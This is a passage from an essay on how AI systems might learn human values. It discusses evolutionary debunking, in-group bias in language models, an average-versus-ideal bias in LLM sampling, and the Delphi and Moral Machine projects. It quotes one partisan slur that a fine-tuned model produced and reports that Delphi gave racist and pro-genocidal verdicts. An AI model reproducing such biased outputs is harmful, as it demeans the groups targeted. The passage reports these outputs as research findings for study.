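But nobody can observe the answer, so a designer would have to predict how the manager would think under conditions he has never been in. The prediction might depend on what the manager learned first or whom he talked to. Different people might also reach different conclusions. The Confucian who would shield his father and the one who would put righteousness first had both reflected at length within the same tradition. If such disagreements remain, the procedure gives no guidance in the cases where people most need it.

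### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

Evolutionary debunking arguments bear directly on the choice between evolved drives and considered judgment. Dale and Saad explain them in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024) with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

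According to one debunking argument, natural selection shaped people's values by what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If so, the fact that a value feels compelling is no evidence that it is right.

Some of these arguments target all moral values, and others only a few. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who have tried to debunk self-interest, the desire for retribution, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. In-group favoritism is another obvious target, because evolution would have favored people who helped their kin and allies, whether or not those kin and allies deserved more help than anyone else.

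The arguments weaken Sarma and Hay's proposal less than the stronger definition. A first guess about what people value can be useful even if some of those values are indefensible. But a designer who treats evolved preferences as the final standard has to explain why a system should serve a value whose only justification is that it once helped people's ancestors.

The best answer is that there is nothing for such values to be wrong about. Etiquette depends on people's attitudes, so nobody thinks its rules are mistaken just because a different history would have produced different ones. If morality also depends on people's attitudes, then explaining how people came to love their children doesn't show that they are wrong to love them. Defenders of evolved values can add that people also reflect with evolved brains. If an origin in natural selection discredits loyalty, it may also discredit the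 considered judgments that people would use to replace it. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they seem to prove too much.

The best reply for considered judgment is that, even if morality depends on people's attitudes, people also have attitudes toward their own attitudes, and these can change when people learn where a value came from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose this person would drop the belief on learning how it evolved. If the moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, then the belief is mistaken, even though on this view no moral fact exists apart from human attitudes.

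Of the two replies, this one seems the stronger objection to treating evolved preferences as final. Someone who learns that his suspicion of foreigners may have evolved through ancient rivalries between groups might well decide to resist it. He is unlikely to stop loving his daughter when he learns that parental love evolved too. A standard that counts every evolved preference as a value leaves no room for this distinction, but a person can make it by reflecting, even if evolution also influenced how he reflects.

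Debunking arguments also create a risk for systems meant to reflect on people's behalf. Dale and Saad describe an AI whose designers train it to reject prejudices that come from tribal instincts. The AI might then discard everything else with the same origin, perhaps including the warranted belief that friends and family matter. Such a system would judge the manager correctly if his loyalty was only a bias, but it would also treat a mother as having no reason to pay her own daughter's school fees before a stranger's.

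A designer who cannot settle the dispute could have the system weigh the possibilities. Dale and Saad discuss the view that people should handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by multiplying how good an option would be if a moral theory were true by the probability that the theory is true. If the manager endorses his loyalty, hiring the relative is better by 0.85. If he doesn't, hiring the stranger is better by 1. The system should therefore choose the relative only if the probability that he endorses the loyalty is above 54 percent. Dale and Saad also discuss acting on whichever theory seems most likely, which would lower the threshold to 50 percent. Both rules require an estimate of that probability, and the system cannot get one from the record of hires, because the manager would have made the same hires either way.

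## Learning from text: what language models complete and sample

Unlike a record of hires, text might show whether a manager endorsed his loyalty to his relatives, because people write about one another's conduct and what they think of it. The manager may defend himself in an email, and his staff may complain about him online. Language models learn from enormous quantities of such text, so they have had the chance to learn both what people do and what they approve of.

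### What people write down

People choose what to write about, so no collection of text is an accurate count of what people do. Nobody has a reason to mention that a town hired the best-qualified clerk, but if it hires the mayor's nephew, a reporter writes a story, readers post angry comments, the mayor's office insists that he earned the job, and a novelist may later base a comedy on it. Someone who knew about hiring only from such writing would think nepotism much more common than it is. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem in 2013 as reporting bias, people's tendency to write about what is unusual.

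Text doesn't reliably state people's norms either. Of the people who wrote about the nephew, the reporter may have passed no judgment, the readers condemned the hire, the mayor's office excused it and the novelist invented another hire. People also leave many norms unwritten because everyone already knows them. Employers put rules against hiring relatives in staff handbooks because some managers do it, but few families have written down that nobody may eat the pet, a norm that Sarma and Hay's imaginary household robot had to learn by watching. Writers probably over-report disputed norms just as they over-report unusual acts.

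But text has an advantage over a bare record of behavior because it often presents an act together with a judgment of it. A reader who comments "Typical, he hired his nephew again" conveys both that such hires are common and that they are wrong.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) During training, a program adjusts the model to make the word the writer used more likely. The penalty for each word in the text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word.

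Suppose 100 stories begin the same way, but the manager then hires his nephew in 70 of them and a stranger in 30. A model that gives the nephew a 90 percent chance has an average penalty of 0.76, while one that gives him a 70 percent chance has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the text rather than favor the most common ending or the fairest one.

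Those proportions depend on the preceding text. The nephew is a likely completion after "As usual, the manager hired", and the stranger is more likely after "A fair manager would have hired". To predict both sentences well, a model has to represent what managers typically do and what people think managers should do. Training it to predict text doesn't specify which of the two it should adopt.

The program writes text by drawing a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the sentence and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program always picks the most likely word.

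A model with only this training is a base model. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on example answers or human ratings so that they behave as assistants. Only a base model's output is evidence of what a system learns from ordinary text alone.

### "We are" and "They are"

People readily favor their own group, even when the grouping is arbitrary. In one line of psychology experiments, people discriminated based only on whether others preferred the same painter, Klee or Kandinsky.

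Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, looked for the same tendency in language models. They had each of 56 models write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and a second program showed similar trends. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) published an expanded version covering 77 models under the same title in *Nature Computational Science*. Nearly all the base models and some of the tuned ones favored the in-group and disparaged the out-group.

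In the preprint's pooled results for all the models, adjusted for sentence length and variety of words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are" than after "We are".

Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, the odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Odds 93 percent higher would be about 0.83, meaning that 45 percent of the "We are" sentences were positive. The share of positive sentences would rise by half, although the odds would nearly double.

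The researchers ran the same analysis on sentences from four large collections of web text commonly used to train models. In this mostly human writing, the odds of a positive sentence were 68 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 69 percent higher after "They are". Of the 56 models, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average for in-group praise, and 42 did not for out-group hostility.

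Next-word training should produce such a match. Facebook's rankings could exaggerate a slight difference in clicks, but a language model that draws its words at random can reproduce a slight difference without exaggerating it.

It is less clear that the sentences measure loyalty to a group. Companies and clubs often introduce themselves on the web with "We are", and they describe themselves favorably. One model in the study described its "we" as "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level", which could have come from a recruitment page. "They are" may refer to rival supporters, but also to shoes or side effects, and human text has the same ambiguity. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models reproduce how people write after these two openings, but weaker evidence about how people regard outsiders.

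Even so, some of the output was plainly hostile to outsiders, and many people would not defend such hostility. Curry and colleagues found that people widely approve of helping their own group, but helping one's group does not require insulting anyone else. The Facebook users whom Agan and colleagues interviewed showed little or no preference for their own group when they rated posts. A base model can learn the insults from text whether or not their writers would endorse them on reflection.

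### Tuning and the choice of training text

In the preprint, instruction-tuned models were less biased than base models, with odds mostly less than doubled. But many tuned models cannot continue from "We are", so the researchers asked them to help finish a sentence and supplied other sentences from the web as context. This longer request may have changed the results. Of the few models that could handle both methods, one was less biased on both measures with the longer request, and another was more biased on both.

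A fairer test compared three families of base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. The tuned versions were significantly less hostile to the out-group but did not praise the in-group significantly less. Perhaps the people who write example answers and rate responses object to insults more than to boasting, although the experiment did not test this.

Across ten model families, larger models produced no more praise for the in-group than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility toward the out-group.

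To test whether the training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained existing models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of praise were 86 percent higher for the in-group, and the odds of a negative sentence were 82 percent higher for the out-group. Afterward, the figures were 361 and 550 percent. A small model trained on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

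The researchers then repeated the training on edited collections. Removing half of the positive in-group sentences, half of the negative out-group sentences, or half of both made the model only slightly less biased than one trained on everything. Removing all the sentences of either kind reduced the bias more. Removing all of both kinds lowered the bias to about the level of the original model or below it, and the preference for the in-group almost disappeared.

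This is strong evidence that biased text makes a model's writing more biased, because the researchers changed the text and observed the result. It is weaker evidence about how to clean up a large model, because they edited only the additional training text, not the original training text, and used a version of GPT-2 with just 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Editing can also remove useful text, since a model never trained on partisan abuse may be worse at recognizing it.

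The bias also appears in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues searched two collections of real conversations, more than half a million with ChatGPT and a million with 25 models. Both users and models wrote more favorably after "We are" than after "They are". Some of this may be ghostwriting, because a chatbot that drafts a company's home page will write praise in the company's voice.

### The average, the ideal and the first answer

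For many kinds of conduct, people can say both what is common and what would be best, and the two answers may be far apart. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) used this gap in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* to test what models produce when a prompt asks for neither. The final version appeared in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*.

The researchers adapted an experiment that the psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues ran on people. In one conversation, the model gives the average number of hours of television people watch. In another, it gives the ideal number. In a third, it gives a number of hours after a prompt that mentions neither an average nor an ideal. The researchers call this last answer a sample. If the sample reflected only what is common, it should fall on the ideal's side of the average about as often as on the other side.

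To compare different topics, they calculate

shift = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*) / |*A* − *I*|,

where *A* is the average, *I* the ideal and *S* the sample. The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below. A shift of 0 means that the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means that it equals the ideal. A negative shift means that the sample moved away from the ideal, and anything above 1 means that it overshot.

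In an early set of answers, GPT-4 gave 8.46 as the average number of lies a person tells in a week, 0 as the ideal number and 3.5 as the sample. The sample was therefore about 59% of the way from the average to the ideal ((8.46 − 3.5) / 8.46 ≈ 0.59).

GPT-4's average was realistic. It falls between the weekly totals of about 7 lies for community members and 14 for students implied by DePaulo and colleagues' diary studies. The model thus represented both a descriptive norm and an ideal, and the wording of the question determined which one it gave.

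GPT-4's ideals were stricter than people's. Bear and colleagues' participants gave an average ideal of 1.17 lies a week. In this set of everyday topics, GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero 19 times, while the participants' average ideal was zero only once, for cheating on a partner. Part of the difference may arise because a few lenient participants are enough to raise an average above zero. But an ideal of zero lies reflects the broad rule against lying without the exceptions that most people accept.

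Sivaprasad and colleagues then extended the test to 500 topics in ten areas, including schooling, health, travel and politics. After they excluded failed prompts and topics where the average and the ideal were the same, 444 topics remained for GPT-4. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 304 of them, or 68 percent. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if both sides were equally likely.

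### When the answer is always three

The two sides may not have been equally likely. GPT-4 answered many of the same questions as Bear and colleagues' participants, and the table compares their answers to three of them.

| Topic | Who answered | Average | Ideal | Sample | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in a week | People | 9.57 | 1.17 | 8.44 | 0.13 |
| | GPT-4 | 8.46 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Hours of TV in a day | People | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 | 0.29 |
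| | GPT-4 | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 0.07 |
| Calories in a day | People | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 | 1.13 |
| | GPT-4 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 5.99 |

A person who ate 3.7 calories a day would starve, so this sample reflects neither ordinary eating nor any sensible ideal. It still counts in favor of the theory because it lies on the ideal side of the average. In this set, 28 of GPT-4's 36 samples lie between 2 and 5, although its averages range from about half a computer crash a week to 2,400 calories a day.

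The pattern is even clearer in a run at temperature zero with 40 topics. GPT-4's sample was 3 for 30 of the topics and between 2 and 4 for the other 10. For hours of sleep per night, it gave an average of 7.5, an ideal of 8 and a sample of 3.

GPT-4's average and ideal differ for 33 of the 40 topics. A program that answered 3 to everything would land on the ideal side of the average for 24 of those 33, or 73 percent, and would pass the researchers' test of statistical significance. This is because most of the topics are things people want less of, such as lies, parking tickets and school bullying. The ideal is below the average for 28 of the 33, so a habit of giving small numbers looks like a pull toward the ideal. GPT-4's sample moved toward the ideal for only two of the five topics with an ideal above the average.

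The wording may have contributed. The paper's appendix lists the request for a sample as a bare phrase, such as the number of lies "for a person to tell in a week". The request for the ideal puts "ideal" before the same phrase, whereas the request for the average asks about lies "a person tells". Someone given only the bare phrase might well take it as a request for advice.

An April 2025 revision of the paper fixes the wording. For the 500 topics, it uses full questions, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day, which are clearly about conduct and should also make a reflexive 3 less likely. But the total of 304 does not show whether GPT-4 still tended to give low numbers, so the result for these topics is suggestive but not conclusive. Separate results for topics with high ideals and topics with low ones would be more convincing.

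The revision keeps the old samples in its appendix and uses them to compare GPT-4 with people. The model's shifts correlated at −0.02 with the human ones, and Sivaprasad and colleagues take this to mean that its values differ from people's. But a near-constant answer of 3 would produce a correlation close to zero whatever the model's values were. Differences in stated ideals, such as zero lies against 1.17, are better evidence of a difference in values.

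Language models may also be bad at drawing random numbers. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, found that models performed below expectations as samplers in controlled settings. A model can give the correct average of a set of numbers and still sample from it poorly. To show that an ideal shifts the sample, an experimenter therefore has to change the ideal while keeping the numbers much the same.

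### A hobby called glubbing

Sivaprasad and colleagues did this with "glubbing", an invented hobby that no model could have read about. They gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. The best grades went to the most hours in one version, the fewest hours in another, and hours near the mean in a third. The table shows GPT-4's average answers over 100 runs of each version.

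| Best grades for | Stated average | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly every time, so it had not misread the numbers. Its samples moved toward the better grades, but did not move significantly when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random. A default answer of 3 cannot explain these results.

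People behave similarly. When Bear and colleagues showed 1,200 participants made-up amounts of a hobby called "flubbing" and asked for the first amount that came to mind, the answers also moved toward the ideal. A formula that multiplies how common an amount is by a weight for its value fitted the human answers best:

P(*x*) ∝ *f*(*x*) × exp(*v*(*x*)).

Here *f*(*x*) is how common the amount *x* is, and *v*(*x*) is how good it is. The second factor has the same form as the choice rule in inverse reinforcement learning. If *f* is a bell curve and *v* changes by a constant *k* per hour, the mean shifts by *k* times the square of the standard deviation. For the mean of GPT-4's samples to fall by about 8.5 hours, *k* would have to be about −0.038. Each extra hour would then make an amount roughly 4 percent less likely than its frequency alone would imply, so a slight preference per hour can add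 up to a noticeable shift.

The experiment's instructions have a weakness. The full text of the first version adds that doctors advise people to glub as much as possible, and the second adds that doctors warn of serious health risks. GPT-4 then had to "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours". After the warning, a helpful assistant might take this as a request to recommend a safe amount. The warning could also explain why the samples moved much further down than up.

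Clearer requests did not remove the shift. When the researchers told GPT-4 to make sure its sample followed the distribution, the downward shift when fewer hours were better shrank from about 8.5 hours to about 2 (the samples averaged 42.9). But the upward shift when more hours were better grew from about 1.8 hours to about 2.8 (the samples averaged 47.8). Even when they told it not to pick higher numbers than were likely, the upward shift was about 2.5 hours. Misunderstanding the request may therefore explain much of the downward shift, but does not seem to explain the upward one.

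Not every model behaved like GPT-4. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, gave samples averaging 54.2 when more hours were better, which fits the theory. When fewer hours were better, its samples averaged 46.9, a small but statistically significant increase over its stated average of 45.2, where the theory predicts a decrease. The smallest Llama 2 model's samples shifted down as predicted when fewer hours were better, but did not shift up significantly when more hours were better.

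### Recovery times and model teachers

Confusing the typical with the ideal could lead to bad medical decisions. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 play a doctor who decides from four symptoms how many weeks a patient needs to recover. For a patient with muscle stiffness, spasms, difficulty swallowing and a fever, it gave 6.5 weeks as the average, 4.3 as the ideal and 5.3 as its decision. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its decision fell on the ideal side of the average. Since the ideal was usually a faster recovery, a hospital that relied on these answers might discharge patients too early.

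GPT-4's decisions rose and fell with its averages, so it was not giving everyone the same number. But some of its apparent optimism could be rounding. About two-thirds of the shifts toward the ideal were half a week or less, and GPT-4's averages often ended in a half, perhaps because it took the middle of a range such as two to three weeks, while its ideals and decisions were more often whole numbers.

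The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate short descriptions on scales from 0 to 7. One described a 25-year-old teacher who captivates her class, grades with remarkable speed and inspires every student to succeed. GPT-4 rated her 1 as an average high-school teacher, 7 as an ideal one and 6.5 as a prototypical one. In 39 of 46 cases across eight categories, including dogs, salads and hospitals, the rating for being a good or typical example differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating.

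The ambiguity is in the language as much as in the model, because people also use "normal" partly to mean common and partly to mean as things should be. If a designer tells a value learner to respect "normal" hiring practices, the system might take this to mean hiring as managers usually do, or as an ideal manager would.

### Larger and more polished models

Sivaprasad and colleagues tested 15 models and concluded that the pull toward the ideal grows with a model's size and with tuning. The clearest comparison is among models from Meta, which releases both base and tuned versions. The table gives the percentage of topics for which the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. The model names include the number of parameters in billions.

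| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 54 | 61 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62 | 69 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61 | 72 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73 | 78 |

The tuned version scored higher in all five pairs, and within each generation the larger models scored higher than the smaller ones. Most of the base models also scored above 50 percent, so if the pull is real, models acquire much of it from text before anyone trains them to be helpful. GPT-4 scored 68 percent, below several of these models, so size is not the only influence.

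The percentages count how often the sample moved toward the ideal, not how far it moved, and greater consistency alone could raise them. Suppose a model's samples are shifted 1 unit from the average toward the ideal, plus random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, about 69 percent of samples will fall on the ideal side of the average. If it has a standard deviation of 1, about 84 percent will, even though the shift is the same. Larger and tuned models may just give answers that vary less. All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

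*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary that Sivaprasad and colleagues wrote for their website, leaves open where the ideals come from. It advises users of language models to treat raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt".

### Hostile sentences and honest numbers

The results of the two experiments seem at first to conflict, since models in one reproduce a human tendency that many people would disown, while models in the other describe people as better than they are.

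But Hu and colleagues compared the models' sentences with human writing and found them similar, while Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the models' samples with the models' own estimates of what people do in real life. A model that wrote exactly as people write could produce both results, because people don't write only about what usually happens.

Suppose a fifth of the numbers people write about weekly lies are advice to tell none, and the rest report the typical 8.46. The numbers in the text would then average 6.77, and a model that matched the text perfectly would show a shift of 0.2 without any preference for honesty. In general, if a share *p* of the numbers are ideals and the others are averages, the expected shift is *p*. This cannot explain the result for glubbing, since nobody had written about it. In that case, the model may have relied on a more general pattern in text, such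 as a tendency for moderate amounts to follow a doctor's warning.

The same reasoning applies to sentences that begin "We are". Their writers usually belong to the group they describe, and they describe it as they would like others to see it. Some of the praise that Hu and colleagues measured may therefore reflect a shift toward an ideal, though only the writers' ideal of themselves. The hostility after "They are" is harder to explain this way. To test whether the explanation holds there too, an experimenter would have to prompt the models to identify which descriptions of outsiders are typical and which are fair, then compare both with the models' ordinary completions of "They are".

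Tuning appears to move both kinds of output toward what people approve. In the matched pairs, tuned models were less hostile to outsiders, and tuned Llama models gave samples on the ideal side more often. This shift is welcome in an assistant that writes to strangers, but it is unhelpful when a model has to estimate how people behave. A designer who wants to know how often managers hire their relatives should therefore ask the model for the rate directly, rather than count how often it happens in stories the model writes. The designer should still check the answer against real hiring records, because the model learned about hiring mainly from people who had a reason to write about it.

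## Learning from stated judgments: Delphi and the Moral Machine

A designer can describe a hire to people and ask whether it was wrong, instead of relying on what they happened to write about hiring. Two large projects have collected such stated judgments. Delphi is a language model that predicts people's verdicts on everyday acts, and the Moral Machine is a website where people decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

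### Where Delphi's judgments came from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi in a 2021 preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, and published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million examples that they assembled from existing datasets.

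About 87 percent of the examples come from one dataset, Social Chemistry. It covers 104,000 situations taken from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column, and a collection of short stories. In one forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote rules of thumb about the situations. Each rule joined a judgment, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am".

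The smaller datasets contain short scenarios, stories with a moral and an immoral ending, and social media posts that crowdworkers checked for offensive content.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb, and the researchers used software to turn them into more than 1.4 million examples, about five per rule. The software rephrased statements as questions, added details of the original situation, varied the grammar and reversed some judgments.

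### From a description to a verdict

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues took a version that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on the Norm Bank. Given a description of an act, Delphi produces a label (good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also take a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" and output agreement or disagreement.

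In effect, the model learns p(*j* | *s*), the probability that people would give judgment *j* about situation *s*. If it outputs only the most likely judgment, it can hide disagreement. Suppose 55 of 100 crowdworkers would call a manager's decision to hire his nephew wrong and 45 would call it okay. The model would output "it's wrong", just as it would if all 100 agreed.

Jiang and colleagues call these judgments "descriptive" because they record what people think is right, without claiming that people are correct. Most are thus evidence of injunctive norms, not of descriptive norms in the psychologists' sense. But some mix the two, such as Delphi's verdict that mowing the lawn during the daytime is "expected", which could mean that people usually do it, that they should, or both.

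### What 92.8 percent measures

Delphi's headline accuracy was 92.8 percent. The table gives the separate scores behind that figure, in percent, alongside those of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that the researchers showed 30 examples before each test.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an act good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Label an act bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
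| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Raters accept the phrase about an act | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Raters accept the reply to a statement | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |

The first three rows compare the models' labels with those in the Norm Bank. For the last two, three crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each answer was plausible. The headline figure matches the average of these last two scores, so it seems to measure how often people found Delphi's answers acceptable, which is easier to achieve than matching the answers they would have given themselves.

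When Delphi had to choose among all three labels, it disagreed with the Norm Bank about one time in five. Some of these disagreements are minor, because the line between a good act and a permissible one is vague. The 98 percent for moral statements is probably high partly because the researchers made the false statements by automatically reversing judgments. This produces statements such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which are easy to reject.

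Delphi also handled changes of context fairly well. It was right on 88.7 percent of 259 situations the researchers wrote by hand, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-3 at its best. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent on the Norm Bank without seeing any examples, but that model dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

Every one of these tests uses crowdworkers as the standard. If they share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it scores higher.

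### Friends, lies and grudges

The large chart of sample verdicts in both papers includes some cases similar to nepotism, white lies and revenge, but no examples of those three. The table combines several of these similar cases with examples from the papers' introductions.

| Act | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Helping a friend | Good |
| Helping a friend spread fake news | Bad |
| Killing a bear | Wrong |
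| Killing a bear to save a child | Okay |
| Skipping work when you pretend to be sick | Bad |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents | Rude |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you | Okay |

Delphi's verdict on helping a friend changes when the help harms other people. Similarly, many of Trompenaars's respondents refused to lie for the friend who hit a pedestrian. Delphi rates killing a bear to protect a child as acceptable, but not setting off a nuclear bomb for the same reason. GPT-3's answer was that setting off the bomb is "good" if it saves one's child. The Norm Bank also contains a phrase about favoring one child over another, but the topic chart where it appears doesn't include a judgment.

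Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* raises the harder case of stealing money to feed one's hungry children. People may disagree about whether this is wrong, and if they do, no verdict can count as the accurate one.

Delphi's verdict on pretending to be sick concerns a selfish lie. Both papers mention "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", but only to show how a rule against lying can conflict with a rule against hurting people. They do not give Delphi's answer in that passage.

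The examples closest to retaliation involve avoiding someone. Delphi labels ignoring a friend's call "rude", but "reasonable" if the two have just had a fight. Being angry at a librarian "for no good reason" does not excuse talking loudly in the library. The model therefore seems to have learned that a real grievance can justify a cold response. These cases are too mild to show how it would label hitting someone back.

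### Biased answers and two repairs

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily prompted the model to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Other answers seemed to favor the rich. Delphi classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and as wasteful only at $15 billion. Within days of the launch, the institute added a disclaimer, and it later required visitors to accept terms.

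Jiang and colleagues measured the bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and they counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements. The rate was about 6 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

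The researchers then added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", and the rate fell from 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The original sentence is ambiguous, because someone who supports the right could still reject the sentence as a description of how the world treats poor people. Some of the original 1.3 percent may therefore reflect how the world treats these groups rather than prejudice against them, though Delphi's outputs still denied some rights to homeless people and North Koreans after the change.

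A low error rate on this test also does not mean that offensive answers were rare in use. The test used rights from the declaration, which few people openly dispute, whereas visitors to the website typed in whatever they thought might cause trouble.

The researchers tried two repairs. They first selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. Training on the corrections produced a new version, Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7 percent of the original statements and 0.1 percent of those with "should". The checkers saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, so they may have accepted some doubtful answers.

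The second repair added explicit rules. Jiang and colleagues took ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The system works in four steps:

1. It rephrases the act and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, along with verdicts from the rules.
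3. It looks for verdicts that contradict one another and drops some, while keeping as many as it can.
4. It takes a majority vote of the rest.

This hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also shows which rule or partial verdict led to an answer, so a person can find and correct mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues take the idea for the hybrid from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments, and twenty years later he argued that general principles should also correct those judgments. Combining judgments and principles in this way is closer to reflective approval than counting verdicts. But the people whose labels went into the Norm Bank did not do the reflecting. The researchers chose Gert's principles for them, and say they did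 so to show that the method works, not because they endorse his theory.

### What Delphi's critics objected to

Zeerak Talat and colleagues responded to the preprint in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and published a broader critique in 2022. They argued that Delphi's method works only if the situations in its data are representative of those that call for moral judgment. Nobody knows what a representative sample would look like, and they saw no evidence that the Norm Bank was one.

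Talat and colleagues also objected that many of the labels are not moral judgments. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the student wants, what would serve the student's goals or what the rules require. They regard only the last as an ethical question, and the wording does not show which one the person means.

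In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues say they deliberately included a wide range of social judgments, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a fair reason to include table manners, but it doesn't explain why an allergy belongs in the same data.

Delphi's developers also respond to the objection, citing Talat and colleagues' 2022 critique, that morality is too personal and contested to teach to machines. They accept that moral differences matter, but cite evidence of widespread agreement, including Curry and colleagues' study of 60 societies, and suggest that it may be possible to teach AI systems moral universals. They add that Delphi predicts judgments and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

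The reply rebuts the claim that people share no moral ground. It is weaker as a defense of Delphi, because Curry and colleagues found approval of broad kinds of cooperation, such as helping kin. A model could learn all of those values and still have no basis for ranking them when they conflict. Many of the Norm Bank's labels also concern far more local norms, such as those about phone calls and funeral clothes.

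### Whose norms the labels record

The people who labeled Delphi's training data were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, who are not a representative sample even of Americans. Delphi has learned a few facts about customs elsewhere. It classifies greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classifies eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean.

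More data from the same people could not show that a norm is universal. Researchers would need judgments from many unrelated societies, with the same act described in terms that people in each would understand, and they would need to include acts that people disagree about. One of Delphi's source datasets excludes divisive cases such as mercy killing by design, so agreement about the remaining scenarios is partly a result of how they were chosen.

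### Whom should the car spare?

The Moral Machine reached far more places. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by millions of people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, participants saw 13 accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone, and chose between two outcomes for each.

The accidents varied in nine ways. Some set people against pets, passengers against pedestrians, or a larger group against a smaller one. They also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and the characters' sex, age, fitness and social status. By varying these features across millions of accidents, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared.

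The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people of higher status, which the researchers tested by comparing male and female executives with homeless people. The researchers stress that they do not endorse valuing some people above others or want cars to do so.

The researchers found three clusters of countries with similar preferences, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* adds that preferences did not differ markedly by age, education, income, gender, politics or religion among the 491,921 respondents who gave those details.

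The Moral Machine data are better evidence about universality than Delphi's labels, but only 130 countries had 100 or more respondents. The respondents were all volunteers who had internet access and wanted to try a website about car crashes, so even a large national sample may not represent the country.

### A rule against weighing people

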